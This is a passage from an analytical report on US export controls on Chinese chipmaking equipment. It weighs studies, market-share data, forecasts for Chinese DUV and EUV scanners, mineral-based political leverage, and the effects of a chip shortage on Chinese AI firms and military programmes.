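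The best comparison group comes from a 2007 US rule restricting goods with possible military uses in China. The United States had proposed restricting 77 categories in 2006 but dropped 18 of them from the final rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported the dropped ones, using customs, company and patent records up to 2013. The affected companies' imports of the goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. These companies raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that already supplied such goods filed more than four times as many patents related to them.

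The patent applications are strong evidence that denial makes companies try harder, but weaker evidence that they succeed, because an application doesn't show that a machine works in a factory. The 2007 rule was also much milder than the current ones, which cut Chinese toolmakers off from parts and foreign advisers as well.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that, among companies traded on mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, those that were blacklisted raised both research spending and patent applications. But a blacklisted company can also lose American inventors it used to work with, which reduces the number and quality of its patents. Foreign technology also becomes scarcer. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent filings in China fell by 12–40% in the fields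 Washington restricted, relative to other fields.

The financial results look much worse for China. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) followed 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List from 2012 to 2024. Relative to similar companies, their revenue fell by 58%, their staff by 33% and their assets by 36%, while their ability to pay their debts didn't change significantly. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although only companies listed before 2020 had five years of results.

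These figures are a poor guide to SMIC. The sample covers many industries and includes only companies that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after they were blacklisted. Their revenue before blacklisting averaged about 700 million yuan, whereas SMIC's was roughly 27 billion in 2020, the year the US Commerce Department blacklisted it, and about twice that by 2024. A company that Beijing considers essential gets subsidies, customers and licences that an ordinary blacklisted company does not. Albertson and colleagues also note that they did not study controls on types of equipment.

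Bonnet and colleagues studied monthly trade in 32 categories of goods from January 2017 to August 2024. After the American rules, US exports to China of the affected chips fell by 21%, but US exports of chipmaking equipment to China did not change significantly. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The EU's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%, and most of the increase came eight months or more after a new rule.

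Some Chinese factories replaced American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. According to McGuire, between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese organisations that American companies could not freely supply. But the 66% rise overstates the switch, because it includes exports from Singapore, where American toolmakers have factories, and scanners that Chinese buyers were stockpiling and could never have bought from an American company. A second method, which gives large shipments less weight, puts the rise at 23%.

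These studies show that blacklisted companies tend to shrink and spend more on research, and that trade moves to suppliers the rules don't restrict, but none of the studies measures the output of advanced chips.

### Did denial push China towards its own machines?

Critics of the restrictions, including ASML's finance chief, say that denying China equipment eventually creates the industry the restrictions were meant to prevent. The best version of the argument is about how toolmakers learn.

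A new etching machine improves when a factory runs thousands of wafers through it, spoiling some of them, and tells the maker what went wrong. A factory that can buy a proven American machine has no reason to do this, even if the government wants it to. American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese factories competing at the leading edge would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines. The October 2022 rules took away the American option, which gave Chinese toolmakers customers that years of subsidies had not. American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to run with half its machines Chinese-made, which it says was "inconceivable" in 2022.

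Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen in a way that fits this account.

| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 8% |
| 2023 | 9.6%, 14% or 15%, depending on the source |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 35% |

The last two figures come from Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS and are hard to reconcile with the trade data. Imports were about $49 billion in 2024 and $51 billion in 2025. If those were 75% and 65% of the market, Chinese toolmakers sold about $16 billion of machines in 2024 and $28 billion in 2025. But Naura, the largest of them, had revenue of only about $4 billion in 2024. The percentages may count machines instead of money, or only new orders, in which case the table exaggerates the jump after 2023. Even so, Chinese toolmakers' share has clearly risen.

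The usual reply is that China wanted to replace foreign machines long before anyone denied it access to them. A September 2015 government roadmap, whose targets Allen lists, called for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm by 2025. It also called for them to make an immersion scanner by 2025 and an EUV scanner by 2030. China built dominant industries in solar panels and electric cars without American controls to provoke it.

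This reply is weak because it shows that the government wanted Chinese machines, while the critics' point is that chipmakers did not. The 2020 target supports the critics, because Chinese toolmakers were supposed to supply half of that older equipment by then, but their overall share was still under 8% a year later. Solar panels are a poor comparison, as Allen accepts, because the machines that make them are much simpler.

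Research spending supports the reply better. Allen found that research spending at China's eight largest publicly traded toolmakers was growing very fast before the controls and kept growing afterwards, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He offers two possible reasons for the slowdown. The 2022 rules cut toolmakers off from foreign parts and experts, and stockpiling of foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. Either way, denial hindered Chinese toolmakers at first, even as it made customers more willing to buy from them.

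The October 2022 rules alone seem to have given Chinese companies only a modest push to replace American suppliers, but all American cutoffs of Chinese technology companies together probably gave them a large one. YMTC began removing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time. Allen uses the case to show that the later rules did not start the process. But the United States had cut off ZTE and Fujian Jinhua a year earlier, and YMTC acted because it expected to be next.

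### Mature and advanced factories

Chinese equipment has made most of its gains in factories that make mature chips. Allen wrote in late 2024 that it was used almost entirely in these factories, and Shivakumar and colleagues think the later gains are probably there too. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Shivakumar and colleagues say the 35% share exceeds the official 2025 target of 30%. But the roadmap set that target for 20–14 nm equipment, and the 35% is a share of the whole market, so it can't show whether China met the target.

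This pattern weakens the simplest version of the critics' argument. Factories making mature chips can still buy most foreign machines, so denial itself can't explain why they switched to Chinese ones. Fear of future rules, government orders and better Chinese machines are likelier reasons. The restrictions contribute to that fear, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other two.

Chinese toolmakers are progressing more slowly in advanced factories, where the restrictions do deny China equipment. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) describes early Chinese machines capable of 7 nm production and says the main barrier to better yields is the lack of close feedback from factories. If so, a ban that forces SMIC to work with Chinese toolmakers gives them the feedback they need, though not yet enough of it. McGuire judged in late 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment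 could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a generation from 2004. That is a harsh test, because a factory can fail it for lack of a single machine, while a Chinese etcher can be useful on a line that still has ASML's scanners.

Using Chinese machines on mature lines can also help advanced production by freeing imported machines for it. But there is little sign that Chinese machines have yet made up for the advanced chip production China lost because of the restrictions.

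### What foreign toolmakers have lost

Critics also argue that lost sales weaken the companies whose lead the restrictions are meant to protect. ITIF, a Washington think tank, makes this argument for the whole chip industry in *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness*. Chip companies have huge fixed costs, so losing a large market cuts the profits that pay for research. They also lose feedback from Chinese customers. But ITIF is mainly concerned about chip sales, and it accepts controls on machines that China can't copy soon.

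So far, toolmakers' sales in China have mostly grown. By Allen's count, the three big American companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly a forecast. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* nevertheless says that American and allied companies "lost substantial revenues". Sales can rise and still be lower than they would have been without the restrictions. American toolmakers' sales to blacklisted Chinese companies fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024, and several companies told CSIS that their growth in China would have been significantly faster if customers had not been designing out American equipment. Some of the growth also came from customers stockpiling equipment, which will reduce orders in later years.

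Research at the New York Fed, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* summarises, looked at American suppliers of many kinds. It found that affected companies ended relationships with the targeted Chinese firms without forming new ones, and that their revenue, profits and employment fell. Toolmakers are better placed to replace lost Chinese sales, because if China makes fewer advanced chips, factories elsewhere will need more machines to make them. ASML's finance chief told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and is not much concerned with where the factories are.

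CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed research. But those years included record Chinese stockpiling and then a worldwide boom in AI chips, so the findings are weak evidence of what toolmakers would lose if they were shut out of China during a slump, with Chinese rivals already supplying their former customers.

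## How long the constraint is likely to last

Chinese companies already sell etching, deposition and cleaning machines in large numbers. But they have built only a few immersion lithography scanners, and the only publicly known Chinese EUV prototype had not printed a chip as of the latest reports. The constraint on advanced chips is therefore likely to last until Chinese companies can make enough capable lithography machines, unless governments lift the restrictions first.

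### Five stages for a new machine

People often treat news of a prototype as news of a substitute for the imported machine. A new tool has to get through five stages, and several of them can take years:

1. A working prototype does its job at least once, with its designers standing by.
2. In a factory trial, a chipmaker runs wafers through the machine and tells the toolmaker what went wrong.
3. In qualification, the chipmaker checks that chips from the machine meet its standards for yield and reliability, one layer at a time.
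4. In volume production, the toolmaker builds dozens of equally good machines a year and keeps them running.
5. At competitive cost, a chipmaker would choose the machine even if it could buy the best foreign one.

The constraint starts to ease at volume production and ends at competitive cost.

ASML's history suggests how long it takes to develop advanced lithography machines. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and its first 7 nm-capable model in 2015, and that TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. ASML shipped demonstration EUV machines from 2006 to 2008 and a full prototype in 2010, but TSMC did not make 5 nm chips with EUV until 2020. Some machines never come into wide use. SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold very few since.

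A whole set of tools is also less likely to be ready by a given date than any one of them. If an advanced production line needs five new Chinese tools, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2030, the chance that all five are ready is 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The chance would be higher if the same factors, such as state money, helped all five.

### Where Chinese tools stand

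Chipmakers rarely announce that they have qualified a machine, so the stages in this table are approximate.

| Type of machine | Stage in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Volume production for memory and mature chips; qualification for some advanced logic layers | AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in factories at the end of 2024 |
| Deposition | Much the same as etching | Over 40% of Chinese purchases in 2025 |
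| Cleaning | Volume production | ACM Research, a specialist, had sales of $901 million in 2025 |
| Inspection and measurement | Volume production for mature chips; little public evidence for advanced ones | 25% of Chinese purchases in 2025 |
| Coating and developing photoresist | Available for about 28 nm | Kingsemi, the Chinese supplier, is working on 14 nm |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Factory trials, with production just starting | Between five and twelve machines planned for 2026 |
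| EUV scanners | Prototype | Produces light but no reported chips |

The shares of purchases come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Lithography's share in the same data is 18%, but most of those machines are for packaging or old kinds of chip.

A high market share doesn't show that a Chinese tool is competitive on cost, because factories may be buying it only to satisfy officials. According to American Affairs, officials since late 2025 have usually rejected plans for new production lines if less than half of the equipment is Chinese, though they give advanced factories more leeway.

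YMTC is the best evidence of how fast Chinese etching and deposition tools can improve when a customer has no alternative. About half its equipment came from American suppliers before the United States cut it off in 2022. American Affairs says it now has a fully domestic line for advanced flash memory, while TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) says more cautiously that it is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. The "fully domestic" claim can hardly include scanners, since YMTC still relies on ASML's. But if it is roughly right for the other machines, Chinese versions went from substitutes to YMTC's main equipment in about four years. Flash memory needs much less from lithography than logic does, so YMTC's experience is weak evidence of how long Chinese scanners will take to develop.

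Chinese toolmakers will have plenty of customers. Goldman Sachs expects spending on chip factory equipment in China to grow from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. But money may not be the main problem. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura jointly described the Chinese tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

### The Chinese immersion scanner

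News reports about Chinese scanners name three companies but may all be describing the same machine. SMEE, founded in 2002, worked for years on an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips. Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022 and part-owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, built the immersion scanner that SMIC has been testing since September 2025. In July 2026 Reuters named the manufacturer of China's first production machines as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital, but only one unnamed source had identified it as the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware says Aishengna seems to have absorbed engineers from the other two companies.

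The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008. It can reportedly print 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multi-patterning, and some sources said it might also make 5 nm chips at a lower yield. The comparison gives reason to doubt the 7 nm and 5 nm claims, because ASML needed seven more years to get from the 1950i to the NXT:1980Di, the model SMIC and others use for 7 nm. Both ASML models print about equally fine lines in one exposure, and most of the improvement was in alignment and speed. Nobody has published alignment or speed figures for the Chinese machine.

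SMIC is also testing it on fairly simple chips. American Affairs reports that SMIC has enough ASML scanners for the most demanding layers of its 7 nm chips, so it has little reason to risk those layers on an unproven machine. The toolmaker therefore learns more slowly. TrendForce cites an estimate that new DUV machines need at least a year of repeated adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

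The machine depends on foreign parts, though accounts differ about which ones. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's. Zeiss says it sells them only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggest that Yuliangsheng could have bought them second-hand. If so, output can't grow much until a Chinese company makes a good enough lens, because the supply depends on how many ASML scanners their owners will dismantle. Taking a lens from a working scanner in China would add no capacity. Huawei has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is trying to make a replacement lens.

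The laser's supplier and capability are equally unclear. SMEE says its 28 nm scanner uses a laser from Beijing RSLaser and is in the last stage of customer testing. American Affairs names a different Chinese supplier, Keyi Hongyuan, for the machine at SMIC, and Tom's Hardware says RSLaser's prototype suits 90 and 65 nm machines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says most parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026.

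SMEE claims that over 90% of the key components in its newest scanners are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages are almost useless for judging independence from foreign suppliers. If a scanner has 20 key components, the lens and the laser are only 10% of them, but the machine can't print anything without either.

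To be safe from export controls, China would have to replace not only foreign scanners but also the materials and machines used with them. Chinese companies have under 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use, and the chairman of one of them, Xuzhou B&C, thinks mass production of the most important advanced resists is five years away. Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the market for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. China can still buy most of these products from Japan.

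### Five machines or twelve

The Information reported in July 2026 that the manufacturer aimed to build about five immersion scanners that year and about 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of 2026.

The higher figure could be a newer target, or it could cover a separate production effort, since the two reports name different companies. It could also include prototypes, as Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three machines to factories for testing by late 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July, when other outlets still expected deliveries later in the year. If that is right, 12 machines by December is plausible. None of the companies has confirmed any of these numbers.

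The difference between five and 12 machines matters little for chip output in 2026, since both are few compared with the 343 immersion scanners ASML has delivered to China. It matters more for predicting 2027. A company that built 12 machines in one year could well build 20 the next, but one that built five would have to quadruple its production to reach 20, with suppliers who are already late.

### Twenty machines against ninety

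Even 20 scanners would be only 22% of the roughly 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024, and that percentage overstates what the Chinese machines could do. If each one processed half as many wafers an hour as an ASML scanner and ran for half as many hours because it broke down more, it would do a quarter of the work, and 20 of them would replace five ASML machines. Five ASML scanners can process about 12,000 advanced wafers a month on the assumptions used earlier for SMIC (50 passes per wafer, at 60% of the theoretical ceiling). The Chinese machines would match that only if they aligned accurately enough for every layer, which nobody has shown.

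Bank of America calculated that ASML would lose only about 2.4% of its sales if China built every machine planned for 2027 (reported in 박 2026, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*). That is about what we should expect, since twenty scanners at €65 million each would cost €1.3 billion, or about 3% of the €43–45 billion in revenue that ASML forecast for 2026.

If China were catching up at a very fast pace, doubling its output every year after 2027, it would build 40 scanners in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 160 in 2030. Including those built in 2026 and 2027, it would have about 305. If each still did a quarter of the work of an ASML machine, the whole fleet would do the work of 76 ASML scanners, fewer than China bought in 2024 alone. If each did half the work, the fleet would match about 150.

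China has enough ASML scanners for SMIC's near-term plans. A shortage of Chinese-made scanners would therefore matter mainly for the expansion planned for 2030, and even then mainly if the MATCH Act stopped China from buying more from ASML.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secretive state project coordinated by Huawei had completed an EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Engineers built the machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, partly from components of older ASML scanners and parts made by Nikon and Canon. Reuters said it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. In October 2026 the head of Huawei's consumer business, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His confirmation does not establish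 how far the work has got. According to American Affairs, the team has very likely produced EUV light, though the journal's sources had seen no independent proof.

The machine first needs much more light to become useful. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a 15-watt prototype from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, that is three to five years from mass production. Exposure time is inversely proportional to the source's power, so if a 600-watt source allows 200 wafers an hour, a 100-watt source allows about 33 and a 15-watt source allows five. A slow scanner could still make test chips, but a factory would need several to replace one of ASML's.

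Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the debris can quickly spoil the nearest mirrors. American Affairs points out that China can reuse the wafer stages and control systems from old DUV scanners, but not the lenses.

Even with a finished scanner, China would also need photoresist that responds to EUV and masks with almost no defects. The machines that draw the patterns on those masks come mainly from IMS, an Austrian company that Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan. American Affairs found no Chinese supplier with a proven equivalent. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, masks and vacuum system each took around ten years to get nearly ready for volume production. Engineers can work on all four at the same time, but a delay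 in any one delays the whole machine.

Beijing wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even then, the machine would only be starting factory trials. ASML took ten years to get from its full prototype to 5 nm production at TSMC. If China took half as long, it would reach that point in 2033 with first chips in 2028, or in 2035 with first chips in 2030.

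### What the forecasters expect

| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese targets | About 20 machines in 2027 | Working chips by 2028 |
| American Affairs (February 2026) | Mass production possible by mid-to-late 2027 | At best a few chips by 2027; otherwise pilot lines around 2030, or later |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
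| UBS (September 2026) | High-volume production in 2–5 years, so 2028–2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | After 2030 for advanced machines generally | After 2030 |
| AI Futures Project (June 2026) | Large-scale 7 nm production in 2032–2038, probably about 2035 | Large-scale 5 nm production in 2037–2044 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different stages. UBS predicts when China will build immersion scanners in volume, while the AI Futures Project predicts when Chinese factories will use them to make 7 nm chips at scale. Both could be right if China builds its hundredth scanner in 2030 and needs until 2034 to make the scanners accurate enough for 7 nm production. The term "pre-commercial" is even less precise, since it would have described ASML's EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

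UBS bases its forecast on patents. Its analysts compared Chinese filings on light sources and lasers with ASML's and judged that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The method is systematic, but a secret state project may not publish its best ideas, and a patent doesn't show that a machine works. The comparison also covers only part of a scanner, which may explain why UBS chose 2004 while the Financial Times chose a 2008 model for comparison.

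The AI Futures Project uses ASML's record to estimate China's timeline in two ways. The first assumes China will take as long as the whole industry did, which was 23 years from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to 5 nm production in 2020. If China started in earnest between 2015 and 2021, it would reach 5 nm production between 2038 and 2044. The second assumes China will progress from its current machine at ASML's pace. If the Chinese immersion scanner of 2025 matched what ASML had in 2007, and ASML needed eight to eleven more years to reach 7 nm, China would reach 7 nm between 2033 and 2036. The equivalent calculation for EUV gives 2037 to 2039.

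Both methods rest on the history of one company, ASML, whose timetable partly reflects its customers' needs. Nobody wanted to make 7 nm chips in 2010, so ASML had no reason to hurry. Chinese chipmakers want them now, and Chinese engineers know which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon for its EUV source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to help with software and simulation, but is very uncertain how much, because engineers must still test real machines.

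Other differences slow China down. Its suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, which makes the lasers for ASML's EUV machines. When a wafer comes out badly, engineers at a factory with an immature process may also struggle to tell whether the scanner or another step caused the problem. On balance, the early end of the project's range, around 2032 or 2033, seems more likely for immersion DUV than its median of 2035. The case for an earlier EUV date is weaker, because China has to replace much more than the scanner.

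Sceptics outside these groups mostly agree about EUV. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, says in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that China could demonstrate a machine but is unlikely to have one for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. The headline shortens this to "this decade", which ends in 2030, but Ahn's forecast runs to 2036. TNW's headline makes the same mistake with UBS's forecast, so the text of these articles is a more reliable source for dates than the headlines.

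Epoch AI expects SMIC to make no chips denser than 5 nm-class before the end of the decade. It estimates that if memory became less of a limit, with China processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and using 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100s that year. That is at least 12 times Epoch's estimate of what Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, but 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Epoch calls the memory figure optimistic. The calculation also starts from memory supply, so SMIC would need enough scanners to make the matching dies.

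### How earlier forecasts did

| Forecast or expectation | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE would finish a 28 nm immersion scanner by late 2022 | SMIC received the first such Chinese machine in summer 2025 | Nearly three years too early |
| The US rules of October 2022 would stop Chinese factories making the most advanced chips they already could | Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm SMIC chip in 2023 | Wrong |
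| YMTC might leave advanced flash memory by 2024 (TrendForce, 2022) | YMTC was selling chips with 270 layers by early 2025 | Wrong |
| SMIC's N+3 would appear in 2025 or 2026 with over 130 million transistors per mm² (SemiAnalysis, 2023) | It appeared in late 2025 with 113 million | Right date, too dense |
| No chipmaker dared to use Chinese lithography (a Chinese chip executive, 2023) | SMIC began testing a Chinese scanner in 2025 | Overtaken in two years |
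| China was 10–15 years behind in lithography (ASML's chief executive, 2024) | SMIC was testing a machine like ASML's of 2008 a year later | Plausible, but too early to score |

China has done better than sceptics expected with the foreign machines it already owned, but its toolmakers have fallen short of what they promised on new scanners. The failed predictions about SMIC and YMTC assumed that losing access to new equipment or American engineers would quickly stop production. SMEE's failure was different because the toolmaker had to build a machine that did not exist in China.

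Claims about EUV have been the least reliable. In March 2025, DIGITIMES's *China's EUV breakthrough* relayed reports that Huawei would begin trial production in the third quarter and introduce an EUV machine in 2026. More than a year later, there was still no report of a chip made with it. In late 2023, an SMEE shareholder claimed that the company had a 28 nm machine, but later deleted the claim.

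If Chinese scanner targets keep slipping by about three years, the 20 machines planned for 2027 will arrive in 2030 and the first EUV chips in 2031. A single missed target is weak evidence for a three-year delay, but the resulting dates agree fairly well with the independent forecasts.

### Politics could end it sooner

An agreement between governments could get Chinese factories better machines long before Chinese engineers can build them. China's strongest leverage is its control of minerals. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and since April 2025 it has required export licences for seven of them, including two that are vital for strong magnets. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, and then suspended them for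 a year as part of a truce with Washington.

That suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, after a two-month extension. A separate suspension, of controls on gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States, runs to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) wrongly says in its opening that the pause lasts "through 2027", but later gives the date as 27 January. Neither suspension covered the licences of April 2025, which remain in force.

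This pressure has already changed American policy. In July 2025 Washington dropped its restriction on design software when China agreed to ease rare-earth exports, and that November it suspended the affiliates rule. Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports that both governments formalised the latest extension, which suggests that the affiliates rule is still on hold. Neither concession removed any machines from the control list. So far, Chinese retaliation seems to have done more to stop Washington from adding restrictions than to make it remove old ones. This retaliation is a likely reason, though not the only possible one, that the American list of controlled machines has hardly changed since December 2024.

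Japan is also exposed to China's export controls. American Affairs reports that China now refuses Japanese requests for controlled products by default, and argues that this makes Tokyo less likely to tighten its own rules. The new Chinese scanner needs some Japanese parts, so Tokyo's decision affects both what China can buy and how fast it can replace ASML.

Washington could also relax the restrictions for its own reasons. The Trump administration has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip more powerful than anything Huawei makes. American Affairs expects American toolmakers to argue that it makes little sense to sell China such chips while refusing it the machines to make older kinds of memory. Imported AI chips would reduce China's shortage even if its factories didn't improve. If governments allowed foreign machines back into China, Chinese toolmakers would probably lose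 customers.

Congress may push the other way with the MATCH Act, which would make the restrictions harder for a president to trade away and cut off foreign parts for Chinese scanners just when Chinese factories most wanted to buy them. But TNW points out that although Dutch licences for immersion scanners give Europe leverage, China may be building such scanners in volume within five years. Stricter rules on them would therefore constrain China more in 2027 than in 2031, whereas the ban on EUV should remain effective well into the 2030s.

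### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2031

| Date | The constraint is easing if | The constraint is holding if |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Washington relaxes equipment rules to keep Chinese minerals flowing | The truce continues, or ends, with no change to those rules |
| End of 2027 | Factories have about 20 Chinese immersion scanners and use some to make chips for sale | They have fewer than ten, still in trials |
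| End of 2028 | The EUV machine has printed a working chip, and new immersion scanners have Chinese lenses | EUV is still at the stage of producing light, and scanners still need second-hand lenses |
| During 2029 | A new US president loosens the rules, or SMIC prints its finest 7 nm layers on Chinese scanners | The rules stay, and SMIC keeps those layers on ASML machines |
| End of 2030 | A trial line makes 7 nm chips with only Chinese machines, as Chinese industry leaders have proposed | All-Chinese lines get no further than 28 nm |
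| End of 2031 | China builds 90 or more immersion scanners a year that work nearly as fast as ASML's | It builds a few dozen, and factories avoid them when they can |

The MATCH Act could itself expire at the end of 2031 if it became law in December 2026 with the House's five-year limit.

What Chinese factories buy is much better evidence of whether Chinese machines can replace foreign ones than announcements of new machines are. Chinese competition can't explain the fall in China's share of ASML's machine sales from 19% to 14% between the first and second quarters of 2026, because China had only a handful of its own immersion scanners and a large stock of ASML's. The most convincing sign would be a Chinese factory choosing a Chinese scanner when it had a valid Dutch licence for an ASML one.

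## What a shortage of chips does to Chinese AI and military programmes

A shortage of advanced chips hurts Chinese AI companies much more than it hurts Chinese arms factories. The harm to the AI companies depends on what chips they can import, smuggle or rent abroad. The United States' gain from the delay depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to shift the balance of power between the two countries.

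### Which uses need advanced chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of their memory and of the links between them matters as much as how fast they calculate. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, OpenAI needed about 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

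Serving a model, or running it for users once it is finished, takes far less computing per request than training it, but the total across all requests is large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from Chinese AI companies' activities that they need chips equal to at least 558,000 Nvidia H100s. Training accounts for about 128,000 of these, which leaves some 430,000 for serving. A shortage may therefore lead to slow or rationed services before it leads to worse models.

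ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that China's huge output of mature chips doesn't matter for AI, because no quantity of car and appliance chips can train a leading model.

Most military hardware also runs on mature chips. Designers of radars, missiles and armoured vehicles know in advance what kind of signal the chip must process, and they often care more about withstanding heat and vibration and about decades of steady supply than about speed. Restrictions on advanced chipmaking therefore do little to slow production of this hardware.

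### What the Chinese military wants

The best public evidence of military demand comes from the purchase requests of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) summarises a study of thousands of these requests by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works. The PLA wants AI to pilot unmanned vehicles, identify targets, coordinate drone swarms and track submarines. It also wants systems that combine battlefield data and advise commanders, possibly because Chinese strategists doubt the quality of their officers.

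Only some military uses of AI need advanced chips. Bresnick lists large language models, decision support and combining data from many sensors among these, but says that several other uses, especially recognising objects in images, can work without such chips. He favours strict controls but thinks it unreasonable to expect them to endanger all of China's military AI plans.

Many of the requests are also for small sums and short projects, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply. Such projects may need very few chips. Chinese smugglers have told reporters of customers who order 200 or 300 at a time. A military laboratory that bought 300 H100s would have about 0.01% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Even if denying China chipmaking equipment cut the national supply by 90%, the government could still give that laboratory all the chips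 it requested.

A shortage could hurt the PLA more through the civilian models it adopts. DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in PLA purchase requests. If a lack of chips makes DeepSeek's models worse, the military systems built on them will also be worse. The PLA would also need many more chips if it moved from trials to running large models for thousands of units at once.

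Purchase requests show what officers asked for, not necessarily what they received or used, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public documents. The requests contradict the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the Chinese military is not interested in his company's products. However, Bresnick found no sign that American companies supply the PLA directly and thinks that distributors probably supply it.

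### What Chinese developers say, and how they adapt

Chinese AI companies complained publicly about computing power in November 2026. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that losing access to advanced chips could delay a future generation of Tencent's Hunyuan model and "sets everyone back in China". A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports both remarks, along with an analyst's claim that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

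Executives have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, since it lets them blame Washington rather than their own engineers for a late model. But DeepSeek has acted as if the shortage is real. According to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026), users reported in November that the company had begun to cap daily use for people who don't pay, limit the length of their requests and cut off long conversations, which take more computing.

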